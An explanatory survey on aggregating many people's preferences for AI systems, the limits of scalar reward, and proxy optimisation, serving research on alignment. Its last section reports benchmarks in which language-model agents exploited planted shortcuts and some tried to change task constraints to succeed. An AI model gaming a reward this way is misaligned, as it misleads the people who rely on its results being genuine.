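In the two-player assistance game, a person has nothing to gain by misleading the machine, because both earn the same reward. This is no longer true when one machine serves several people who want different things. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) studies a machine that tries to maximise the sum of several people's rewards, where each person knows and cares about only their own reward. Everyone first demonstrates what they like, and the machine then infers the rewards and acts for the group.

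### Why people exaggerate

Suppose two people share a room, and a machine sets it to the average of the temperatures they choose. One wants 66 °F and the other wants 70 °F. If both choose honestly, the room is set to 68. If the second person chooses 74 instead, the average rises to 70, and the first can bring it back to 66 by choosing 58. On a dial that runs from 50 to 80, they end up choosing 52 and 80, and the first person gets 66 only because the dial has more room at the cold end.

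Some common methods of learning from demonstrations have the same weakness. They look for a reward that reproduces the average features of all the demonstrations, so each person can pull that average towards their own wishes. A second paper titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) proves that a person can efficiently compute the best misleading demonstration for such a method, so manipulating the machine is easy enough to be a practical concern.

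### Two theorems about group decisions

Exaggeration is a special case of a problem that economists have studied for centuries, which is how to combine the preferences of many people. Kenneth Arrow's theorem is about rules that turn everyone's rankings of the alternatives into one ranking for the group. With at least three alternatives and a finite number of people (at least two), no such rule meets all four of the conditions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* lists:

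- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every combination of individual rankings.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone ranks x above y, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's order of x and y depends only on how each person orders x and y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the group always follows.

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a related theorem about rules that use people's rankings, and no chance, to pick a single winner. If people may have any ranking and at least three alternatives can win, then either one person always decides the outcome, or someone can sometimes get a result they prefer by misstating their ranking. Gibbard later proved a similar result for rules that involve chance.

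Both theorems assume that people may have any preferences, so they do not cover the shared room, where each person has a favourite temperature and likes other temperatures less the further they are from it. If three people want 66, 67 and 70, a machine that picks the middle request sets the temperature to 67, and nobody gains by exaggerating. Fickinger and colleagues expect preferences about complex tasks to be less orderly.

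Arrow's theorem also assumes that the rule receives only rankings. A machine given the value of each outcome to each person, on a common scale, could add up the numbers. The multi-principal game assumes that such a scale exists, but the machine observes only what people do.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that people care only about the final outcome, so a false vote does them no harm in itself. This assumption fails when a demonstration has consequences of its own.

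### When a misleading choice is costly

For example, three people vote on three options, with ties broken at random. The options are worth 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to the first person. The second person votes for the second option, and the third person votes for the third. If the first person votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, which is worth 0.33 to them on average. Voting for the second option makes it win, which is worth 0.4, so the first person votes dishonestly.

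If voting means using the option once, before the machine makes its own choice, honesty is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and dishonesty is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that, in this kind of vote, a third of all possible preferences give someone a reason to be dishonest in some situation. When the demonstration counts as much as the machine's choice, only a ninth do.

The effect grows if people demonstrate more often. In what Fickinger and colleagues call the bandit version of the game, each person chooses among the options T times and receives the reward each time. The machine sees the choices but not the rewards, and then makes one choice itself. Let R be the reward from a person's favourite option and d the smallest amount they lose by choosing something else. A person who picks a favourite in less than a share γ of their turns loses more than (1 − γ) × T × d, and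 the machine's choice can give them at most R in return. Such dishonesty therefore never pays if

T > R / ((1 − γ) × d)

If the machine adopts the option that most people chose most often, a person can hide their favourite only by giving it up in at least half of their turns. For the first person above, R is 0.5 and d is 0.1, so honesty is best after more than ten turns.

This guarantee covers a single choice by the machine. If the machine made 1,000 choices, the person could gain 1,000 times as much by misleading it, and honesty would be certain to be the better strategy only after more than 10,000 turns. An assistant that watches people briefly and then acts for years therefore gives them little reason to be honest. People can also lose something outside the game by misleading the machine. In 2016, pranksters took less than a day to teach Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter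 users, to post racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts.

Even when people choose honestly, the machine may not learn enough from their choices. Suppose three options are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to one person, and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to another. The second option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person ever chooses it. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose a machine that carries out a person's choice only if that person has not made it before, so that people move down their rankings. With M options, the best possible total is then at most on the order of √(M log M) times the total the machine achieves.

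### What preference training does with disagreement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback also combines the preferences of many people, although its designers seldom describe it as a voting rule. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B by 1 unit, and the other 40 prefer B by 5 units. The preferences for B total 200 units and those for A total 60, but A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons. The reward model therefore scores A higher than B by ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41, and training moves the language model towards A.

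*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes such a case. A company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. The high-income customers slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. The students who need the grant lose far more from this than the others gain.

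Income is an example of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, which affects people's judgements but is not an input to the reward model. They prove that if raters compare all pairs of answers equally often, the reward model ranks the answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins. This holds mainly because, at the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate equals its actual one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate.

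The Borda count violates Arrow's independence condition. Add an answer C to the example, and suppose the 60 raters rank the answers A, B, C and the other 40 rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now comes first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. B happens to give higher total welfare, but the strength of people's preferences played no part in the result. The majority can also put A back in first place by pretending to like B least. B then wins only 40 per cent of its comparisons with C, and its Borda count drops to 40 per cent.

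No other way of analysing these comparisons would solve the problem, because the 40 raters would make the same choices if they preferred B by 0.5 units instead of 5, but A would then have the higher total. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from such data. Preference training does find the right order if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that giving little weight to strong preferences can be an advantage, since it may be dangerous to cater to the most extreme views.

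A reward model can at least detect disagreement among raters if it estimates a range of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25 per cent of prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. This fell to 13 per cent with a model that estimated the range and penalised answers with a wide range, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent.

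### How much welfare comparisons can lose

These results assume that raters always choose the answer they prefer. In practice, people make more mistakes when they hardly care, and these mistakes contain information about how strongly they feel. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a person chooses x over y with probability

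1 / (1 + exp(−β × (utility of x − utility of y)))

A higher β means more consistent choices. In the example, suppose A is worth 0.2 and B nothing to the 60 raters, while B is worth 1 and A nothing to the other 40. With β = 5, the majority chooses A only 73 per cent of the time and the minority nearly always chooses B, so B wins 56 per cent of comparisons. With β = 20, the majority chooses A 98 per cent of the time and B wins only 41 per cent of comparisons, so more consistent raters lead to the worse outcome.

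Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest possible average utility to the average utility a training method achieves. Some distortion is unavoidable even with unlimited data. Suppose β is 5 and there are many possible answers. For 20 per cent of people, one special answer has a utility of 1 and the others have 0. For the remaining 80 per cent, the special answer has a utility of 0 and the others have 0.1. The special answer's average utility is therefore 0.2, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. But every answer, including the special one, wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, so no method that uses one comparison per person can identify the special answer.

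By refining this example, Gölz and colleagues prove that no such method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

This is 2.53 for β = 5 and close to β/2 for larger values. One method reaches this limit: Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of answers that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other mix. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback does worse:

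| Method | Distortion if training may change the model freely | Distortion if the model must stay close to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Between about β and β²/4 | Can grow exponentially with β |

The exponential growth arises because no single set of scores can fit everyone's comparisons. The reward model fits the most common pairs best and can misjudge a rare pair. That pair may be the one that matters if the language model has to stay close to its original behaviour. Similar problems affect leaderboards that rank chatbots by fitting one score per model to users' votes.

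The bounds assume that everyone has the same β. If one group answers more carelessly than another, its choices look like those of people with weak preferences, and its wishes count for less.

A chatbot can avoid part of the conflict by giving different people different answers. If half the users want one answer and half want another, any single policy satisfies half of them on average, but a policy that takes each user's group into account can satisfy everyone. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents an algorithm that achieves Gölz and colleagues' distortion bound for many groups at once, even if the groups overlap. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08 with this algorithm and 1.28 with Nash learning.

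The designer has to name the groups in advance. To give a group that makes up 1 per cent of users the same guarantee as the whole population, the algorithm needs about 100 times as many comparisons. The method also does not help when one decision affects everyone, such as setting the temperature of a shared room.

### One faithful machine for each person

Giving each person a separate machine avoids the need to combine their values, but the machines still have to deal with each other. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies games in which each principal has one agent and only the agents act. Suppose two principals face a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each agent has the same payoffs as its principal. Both agents defect, so each principal gets 1 instead of the 3 that mutual cooperation would give, even though each agent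 is perfectly aligned with its principal and makes no mistakes.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss can come arbitrarily close to the whole range of payoffs. With payoffs of 101, 100, 1 and 0, for example, each principal gets 1 instead of 100. Good outcomes therefore also depend on how similar the agents' interests are and how well they can overcome their differences, for instance through communication or binding commitments. In simulations of random games, the principals' welfare rose with both of these factors, as well as with the alignment and capability of individual agents.

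Agents that cooperate perfectly may still favour one principal. Multiplying all of an agent's payoffs by ten does not change its preferences, so it remains perfectly aligned with its principal. But if the payoffs of A's agent are scaled from 5, 3, 1 and 0 to 50, 30, 10 and 0, and the two agents maximise their combined total, mutual cooperation is worth 30 + 3 = 33 to them, while letting A exploit B is worth 50 + 0 = 50. The principals then get 5 and 0 instead of 3 each. To avoid this, someone must decide how one person's units compare with another's. The same problem arises when a single machine adds up different people's rewards.

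### Equilibria between values

Agents may also care about things other than their own payoff. *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2021) represents a value as a score between −1 and 1 for each change in the state of the world. A norm restricts what agents may do, and its alignment with a value is the average score over all the sequences of events it allows.

In their worked game, two agents play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 9, 6, 3 and 0. For the value of personal gain, these payoffs score 1, 1/3, −1/3 and −1. For equality, the score after each round is

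1 − 2 × (difference in wealth / total wealth)

where wealth is everything an agent has earned so far. If a norm made both agents cooperate, it would score 1 for equality and 1/3 for gain. A norm that made both defect would score 1 and −1/3, so equality alone gives no reason to prefer the first norm.

Montes and Sierra define an alignment equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium in which each agent maximises its alignment with a value instead of its payoff. They looked for equilibria in two settings. In one, both agents cooperate with fixed probabilities. In the other, the first agent can respond to the previous round, for example by playing tit for tat.

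| First agent values | Second agent values | Equilibrium with fixed probabilities | Equilibrium if the first agent can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | Gain | Both defect | Both defect |
| Gain | Equality | Both defect | Both defect |
| Equality | Gain | Both defect | Both cooperate |
| Equality | Equality | Both cooperate equally often | Both cooperate |

When agents choose their moves with fixed probabilities, one that values equality can only match the other's defection. If it can respond to the other's moves, tit for tat is the best way to keep wealth equal, and an agent that values gain then does best by cooperating. The result therefore depends as much on the available strategies as on the agents' values.

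The bottom entry for fixed probabilities is only roughly right, because chance also creates inequality. In a single round, two agents that each cooperate 20 per cent of the time make different choices in 32 per cent of cases. If one agent never cooperated, this would fall to 20 per cent, so that agent has a reason to stop cooperating. Montes and Sierra leave open when an alignment equilibrium exists. Their game also imposes no norms, so it does not test whether a tax or a ban could move agents to a better equilibrium.

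### Several agreements instead of one

When people's values differ too much for a single compromise, they can form groups that each reach their own agreement. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) describes each person by two sets of numbers, one for how well each option serves each value and one for how much each value matters to them. People also state how far they are willing to move from their position.

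The method combines the bounded-confidence model of opinions with a pull towards each agent's original position. Two agents stay linked only while the distance between their positions is within both agents' tolerances. The members of each connected group end up at the point that minimises the total weighted distance to their original positions.

The weights favour people who care more about a value. In one example, one person gives safety a weight of 0.2 and rates a private car 7 out of 7 for safety, while another gives safety a weight of 0.6 and rates the car 3. If these two formed a group, they would agree on 3.8 instead of the midpoint, 5. But if the first person also claimed a weight of 0.6, the result would be 5, so this method too can reward exaggeration.

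Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues applied the method to 876 people who had taken part in a consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. An earlier study had estimated how these people related six policies to five values, such as cost-effectiveness and the protection of nature. A second data set covered 36 European countries, with each country's views on religion, divorce and same-sex parents. The researchers set the tolerance according to how far apart pairs of participants were:

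| Tolerance | Groups of Dutch participants | Groups of countries |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of pairs are closer than this | 45 | 11 |
| Half of pairs are closer | 8 | 2 |
| Three quarters of pairs are closer | 3 | 1 |
| The largest distance between any pair | 1 | Not tested |

One group of countries was mainly Western European, and the other was mainly Eastern European, with Italy and Portugal. The second group gave more weight to religion. According to the printed results, it also viewed divorce and same-sex parents more favourably, which suggests a labelling error.

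With smaller groups, most people got an agreement closer to their own values than the single one that earlier methods produce. This follows largely from how closeness is measured, since 876 groups of one person each would get a perfect score. At the lowest tolerance, many of the 45 Dutch groups had only one member.

Separate agreements are useful when each group can have its own policy, and Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the municipality could choose different policies for different areas. But groups can still disagree about a decision that affects everyone. Of the eight Dutch groups, one ranked becoming a nationwide supplier of sustainable energy first, and another ranked it last. To choose between them, the municipality would have to decide how much each group's wishes count.

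## What a single reward number can express and what optimising it does

Once people have decided how much each group's wishes count, they still have to express that decision in a form an agent can learn from. Reinforcement learning usually uses a scalar reward, which is a single number rather than a separate number for each value. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of such a reward. If the hypothesis is false, some values cannot be expressed as a scalar reward.

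### Is reward enough?

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reward is enough* that maximising almost any reward in a rich environment is enough to produce intelligence. This claim differs from the reward hypothesis, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, a squirrel that minimises its hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about their location. AlphaZero received a reward only for winning, yet it discovered new openings in Go. An agent that earned a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collected might have to understand tides, persuade people to help and found a company.

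The pebble collector would be intelligent, but nobody would share its goal. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compares the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligent machine that enslaves humanity to make paperclips. The paper's main objection is to using a single number as the reward, because animals and people pursue several conflicting goals and a weighted sum cannot reproduce every way of balancing them.

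Some of their biological evidence is weaker than it looks. A scalar reward can depend on the state, which can include hunger and thirst, so it can be higher for food when an animal is hungry and for water when it is thirsty. The lack of a fixed exchange rate between food and water, which they point out, therefore doesn't rule out a scalar reward. Theorems about what such a reward can express provide stronger evidence.

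### Five conditions on a goal

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) treats a goal as a preference over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over lotteries between histories. It proves that a goal can be expressed as a reward that depends only on the latest step if and only if the goal meets five conditions. The first four are the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms of expected utility theory.

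| Condition | What it requires | A value that might violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other | Justice and mercy, for someone who can neither rank them nor call them equal |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | The will of a majority, which may prefer privacy to speed, speed to low cost, and low cost to privacy |
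| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C does not change which is better | Fair chances: a parent with one toy may not mind which child gets it, but prefer to toss a coin |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B | The absolute priority of life: no chance of death, however small, is worth a dollar |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ, a number from 0 to 1 | Taking turns: who should go next depends on who went last |

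The fifth condition makes rewards add up over time:

utility of a step followed by a history = reward for the step + γ × utility of the history

The discount γ may differ from one step to another, but it cannot be negative. An earlier step may therefore weaken a preference about what follows, but it cannot reverse it. Wanting Ann and Ben to take turns requires such a reversal, because it means preferring that Ben go next if Ann went last, and that Ann go next if Ben did.

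The theorem does not settle whether a goal ought to meet these conditions. People's choices often violate them, but Bowling and colleagues reply that a person may have a consistent goal and fail to act on it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis rules out values that people cannot compare or measure on a common scale.

Bowling and colleagues also assume that two policies are equally good if they lead to the same histories. If nobody offers a bribe, a reward therefore cannot rank an agent that would refuse one above an otherwise identical agent that would take it.

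### A goal that no such reward can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a task with two states and two actions that breaks the fifth condition. A security robot that goes back and forth between a north door and a south door could face such a task. Its policy specifies whether to lock each door or leave it open. The owner wants exactly one door locked and does not mind which.

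Suppose the reward depends only on the door and the action. Let N₁ be the total reward the robot collects at the north door if it always locks that door, and N₂ the total if it always leaves that door open. S₁ and S₂ are the same totals for the south door. The robot visits both doors equally often whatever it does, so its choice at one door does not affect the total at the other.

| North door | South door | Total reward | Acceptable? |
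|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | Open | N₁ + S₂ | Yes |
| Open | Locked | N₂ + S₁ | Yes |
| Locked | Locked | N₁ + S₁ | No |
| Open | Open | N₂ + S₂ | No |

The totals of the two acceptable policies add up to N₁ + N₂ + S₁ + S₂, and so do the totals of the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable policy had a higher total than each unacceptable one, the first sum would be larger than the second. The sums are equal, so no reward of this kind can express the task. Discounting changes the four totals, but the argument still holds.

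The owner could pick one acceptable policy and reward it, for example with 1 for locking the north door and 1 for leaving the south door open. That policy then earns 2 per round trip, but the other acceptable policy earns 0 and each unacceptable policy earns 1. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that for any deterministic policy, some reward makes it optimal. They consider the ranking of all policies more important, because training in complex environments rarely finds the best one. Under the owner's reward, a robot that had learned to lock only the south door would earn more by locking both doors or neither.

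Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or proves that none exists. In their tests on random tasks in small environments, nearly every setting included some tasks that no reward could express. Such tasks were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Even if a task can be expressed in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that works in both, so a designer who does not know where the agent will operate may be unable to choose a suitable reward.

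### Priorities, risk and what could have happened

Skalse and Abate extend the negative results to three large classes of goals. Goals in the first class combine several rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that a scalar reward can reproduce such a goal's ranking of policies only if that reward is a weighted sum of the separate rewards.

Suppose one policy scores 10 for privacy and 0 for speed, and another scores 0 for privacy and 10 for speed. A third policy that chooses between them by coin toss scores 5 for each on average. Someone who judges policies by their lowest average score prefers the third policy. But under any scalar reward, the third policy's expected reward is the average of the other two, so it cannot beat both.

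A single reward number also fails to capture lexicographic priorities, which put one value strictly first and use the next only to break ties, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first is the same. If safety has a weight of 1,000 and speed a weight of 1, a policy that loses 0.001 units of safety and gains 2 units of speed still comes out ahead, by 2 − 1 = 1. Raising the safety weight to a million leaves the same problem for smaller differences in safety.

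In the second class, the agent should avoid risk. In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, the agent prefers a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists explain such preferences by a utility that rises more and more slowly with the total reward, such as its square root. An agent starting from zero then values the guaranteed reward at √5 ≈ 2.24 and the gamble at √11/2 ≈ 1.66. But if it has already received 100, the values are √105 ≈ 10.25 and (√111 + √100)/2 ≈ 10.27, so it should gamble. A reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot make the choice depend on past rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that no such reward can reproduce any of the standard risk-averse utilities in general, at least for discount factors of 0.5 or more.

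The third class concerns what an agent could have done. An example is the instruction "always be able to return to the starting point", which does not require the agent to go back. If the designer knows the environment, an ordinary reward can express this instruction by penalising every state from which return is impossible. But if a door that used to open from both sides now locks behind the agent, the list of penalised states is wrong, so no single reward is right in all environments. A requirement that people can always switch a machine off has the same form.

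### What memory adds

A reward that may depend on the whole history can express any goal that meets the first four conditions. Bowling and colleagues construct it by setting the reward at each step to the change in the utility of the agent's history so far.

The security robot only needs to remember what it did at the previous door. It earns 1 whenever it does the opposite, so both acceptable policies earn 1 per visit and the others earn nothing. The risk-averse agent only needs to keep a running total. Its reward is the increase in the square root of that total, so gaining 5 on top of 100 earns √105 − √100 ≈ 0.25.

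In general, the reward may have to distinguish every possible history, which takes a lot of memory. With two actions per visit, there are about a million histories of 20 visits. An agent that has to learn each history's value separately will rarely see the same one twice, which is one reason Abel and colleagues leave such rewards aside.

Part of the dispute over *Reward is enough* comes from this difference. Silver and colleagues state that a scalar reward can represent risk-averse utilities, which seems to contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem. The two statements can both be true because Silver and colleagues define the environment so that its responses, including the reward, may depend on the entire history.

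Memory does not help if a goal violates independence. Suppose average damage must not exceed 1, and compare two options:

- Option A earns 1 and does no damage.
- Option B earns 3 and does 2 units of damage.

Only A is allowed. If each option instead goes ahead only when a coin lands heads, and nothing happens otherwise, B earns 1.5 and does 1 unit of damage on average. That damage is within the limit, so B is now better than A, which earns 0.5 on average. Whether B is acceptable depends on what would have happened if the coin had landed tails, which the agent's history does not contain.

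A penalty on the variance of the total has the same effect. If an agent scores a lottery by its mean minus its variance, a guaranteed 2 beats a guaranteed 0. If both options instead carry a 50% chance of −10, their scores become −40 and −30, which reverses the order. Bowling and colleagues attribute a problem of this type to their fifth condition and propose enlarging the state to fix it. That can make the right policy optimal in their example, but no reward can reproduce the whole ranking, because the ranking violates independence.

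| Goal | Reward for the latest step | Reward that may depend on history |
|---|---|---|
| Lock exactly one door | No | Yes, by remembering the last action |
| Avoid risk through a concave utility | No | Yes, by remembering the total |
| Put one value strictly first | No | No |
| Keep average damage below a limit | No, except in trivial cases | No |
| Always be able to return | Only in a known environment | Only in a known environment |

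### Lists, limits and priorities

One alternative is to give the agent a reward vector, which has a separate number for each value. Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that reward vectors can single out any set of deterministic policies, except in degenerate cases. The security robot could receive one reward for each door it locks and another for each door it leaves open. If the owner requires at least 1 of each per round trip, only the two acceptable policies qualify.

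A list of separate rewards also lets an agent learn policies for many different trade-offs and switch between them when people's priorities change. Vamplew and colleagues argue that this makes decisions easier to review, since people can see what the agent gave up and for what. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. A system with separate objectives could detect that it has no information about which trade-off people want, and then ask them or shut down.

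Another approach is to maximise one reward subject to a limit on another quantity. A learning algorithm can subtract a penalty for each unit of damage and raise the penalty as long as average damage exceeds the limit. With options A and B above, the penalty settles at 1 per unit, where B scores 3 − 2 = 1, the same as A. The best permitted policy chooses each option half the time, which gives an average reward of 2 and average damage of 1. But with this penalty every mixture of A and B scores 1, so the agent still needs the limit to choose among them.

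Lexicographic learning maximises the most important reward first, then improves the next one without giving up any of the first. Since a learner's estimates are never exact, two policies hardly ever tie on the first reward, so the second would have almost no influence. The designer therefore has to choose how large a loss in the first reward to tolerate, which turns the strict priority into another limit. Skalse and Abate cite existing algorithms for limits and priorities, and suggest that gradient methods could handle any smooth rule for combining several rewards.

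A defender of scalar reward can reply that the agent still has to choose one action, and that any rule for choosing fixes a trade-off. Putting safety strictly first means that no gain in speed can justify any loss of safety. A limit on damage gives damage no weight until the agent reaches the limit. Judging policies by their lowest score gives weight only to whichever value scores worst. A list of rewards postpones the trade-off until someone has to choose an action.

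This reply is correct, but it does not show that a weighted sum is the right way to trade off objectives. Silver and colleagues argue that methods for several objectives solve special cases, and that such solutions seldom generalise. Vamplew and colleagues answer that a single reward is the special case, because it is a vector with only one component. Vector rewards have a drawback when several agents interact. A finite game with scalar payoffs always has a Nash equilibrium, possibly a mixed one, but Vamplew and colleagues note that a game with vector payoffs may have none.

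### When the reward leaves something out

The security robot is a failure of expression, which neither more data nor better training can fix. In a failure of learning, a suitable reward exists, but the system infers the wrong one from people's behaviour or never finds a policy that scores well on the right one. The house-building assistant that PPO trained to do almost nothing is an example. In a failure of optimisation, the agent gets better at raising the reward it was given, but the results get worse because the reward is only a proxy for what people want.

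Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study proxies that omit something people care about. In their example, a platform's value to its designers is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The recommendation system maximises only the first two attributes, because the others are harder to measure. Suppose it starts with 1 for each of these and 7 for each of the others, and shifts resources evenly:

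| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and the true utility rise together. After 5, each further gain in the proxy lowers the true utility, because the loss in diversity and well-being is larger than the gain.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss of utility can be unlimited. Their theorem assumes that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns and rising costs are typical reasons for this. The theorem also assumes that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Under these assumptions, optimising any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually brings utility below any given level, whatever algorithm the agent uses.

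The platform does not quite fit the theorem, although the paper presents it as an example. Pushing well-being below zero makes its square larger again and frees no attention, so the utility stops falling at 14.1. Utility would fall without limit if, for example, raising a measured attribute to x left 10 − x²/10 of an omitted attribute and utility were the sum of the two. It would peak at 12.5 when x is 5, then drop to −10 when x is 20 and −890 when x is 100.

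One remedy is to forbid the agent to change the omitted attributes, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is difficult if nobody can list those attributes. Another is to update the proxy regularly so that it contains the attributes that currently matter most. On the platform, these are revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5. Updating the proxy works if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. But people must also know how much each attribute currently matters, including well-being, which the designers left out because they could not easily measure it.

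### Which proxies are safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. Increasing an unhackable proxy therefore never lowers the true reward.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. It gives some better and worse policies the same score, but it never ranks a worse policy above a better one.

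This safety disappears if the robot may act at random. Compare cleaning the kitchen for certain with cleaning only the attic half the time:

| Policy | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the kitchen | 0 | 1 |
| Clean the attic with probability 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The proxy now ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the agent can use any stochastic policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

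By this strict standard, nearly every proxy is hackable, including many that would do no harm in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore suggests a looser definition. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and requires the proxy to be correlated with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy makes the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. If the recommendation system stopped when revenue and engagement were 6 each, the true utility would be 19.5, which is below the peak of 20 but above the initial 16, so this would not count as hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition to prove that its repaired proxy is no longer hackable.

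### Goodhart's law as geometry

A geometric argument explains why a proxy can help at first and then do harm. Each policy can be treated as a point whose coordinates give how often it takes each action in each state. The total reward is a weighted sum of these coordinates, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in which the total rises fastest. The agent can move in that direction until it reaches the boundary of what is possible, and then it has to turn.

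For example, an assistant has 12 hours to answer questions. Hard questions take two hours each and easy ones take one. The proxy is the number of answers, but only answers to hard questions are useful. Training that follows the proxy's direction increases both types equally:

| Hard answers | Easy answers | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
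| 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

Four answers of each type use up the time. After that, the assistant can raise the proxy only by replacing each hard answer with two easy ones, and as it does so the true reward falls to zero.

Here, the proxy's direction is 45 degrees from the true one. After the turn, the assistant's path is about 72 degrees from the proxy's direction. The true reward rises as long as the path is less than 90 degrees from the true direction, and that angle is at most the sum of the other two. A designer who knows only that the proxy is within θ degrees of the true reward can therefore stop training once the path is more than 90 − θ degrees from the proxy. In the example, this stops the assistant at four answers of each type.

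Early stopping avoids harm but gives up possible gains. The assistant answers only four hard questions, when the best policy would answer six. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that, in every test, a rule of this kind prevented the true reward from falling, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule also requires a limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, even though the designer cannot write the true reward down.

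### Reward hacking in current models

Recent measurements of reward hacking in language-model agents differ widely. *BAITBENCH* (August 2026) planted optional shortcuts in three machine-learning tasks and found that agents based on seven models exploited them in 57 per cent of runs. The rate was 76 per cent for Claude Opus, 50 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 21 per cent for Kimi. Kimi's low rate partly reflects runs in which the agent did not engage with the task, and excluding those runs raises it to 47 per cent. Adding a validation rule to the prompt reduced GPT-5.4's rate from 62 to 38 per cent, but the overall rate only from 60 to 54 per cent.

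*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (May 2026), which tests agents that use tools, found much lower rates, from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Some models tried to change a task's constraints to succeed, especially in harder versions. The two benchmarks use different tasks and offer different opportunities to cheat, so a low rate in one does not mean a model is safe in the other.

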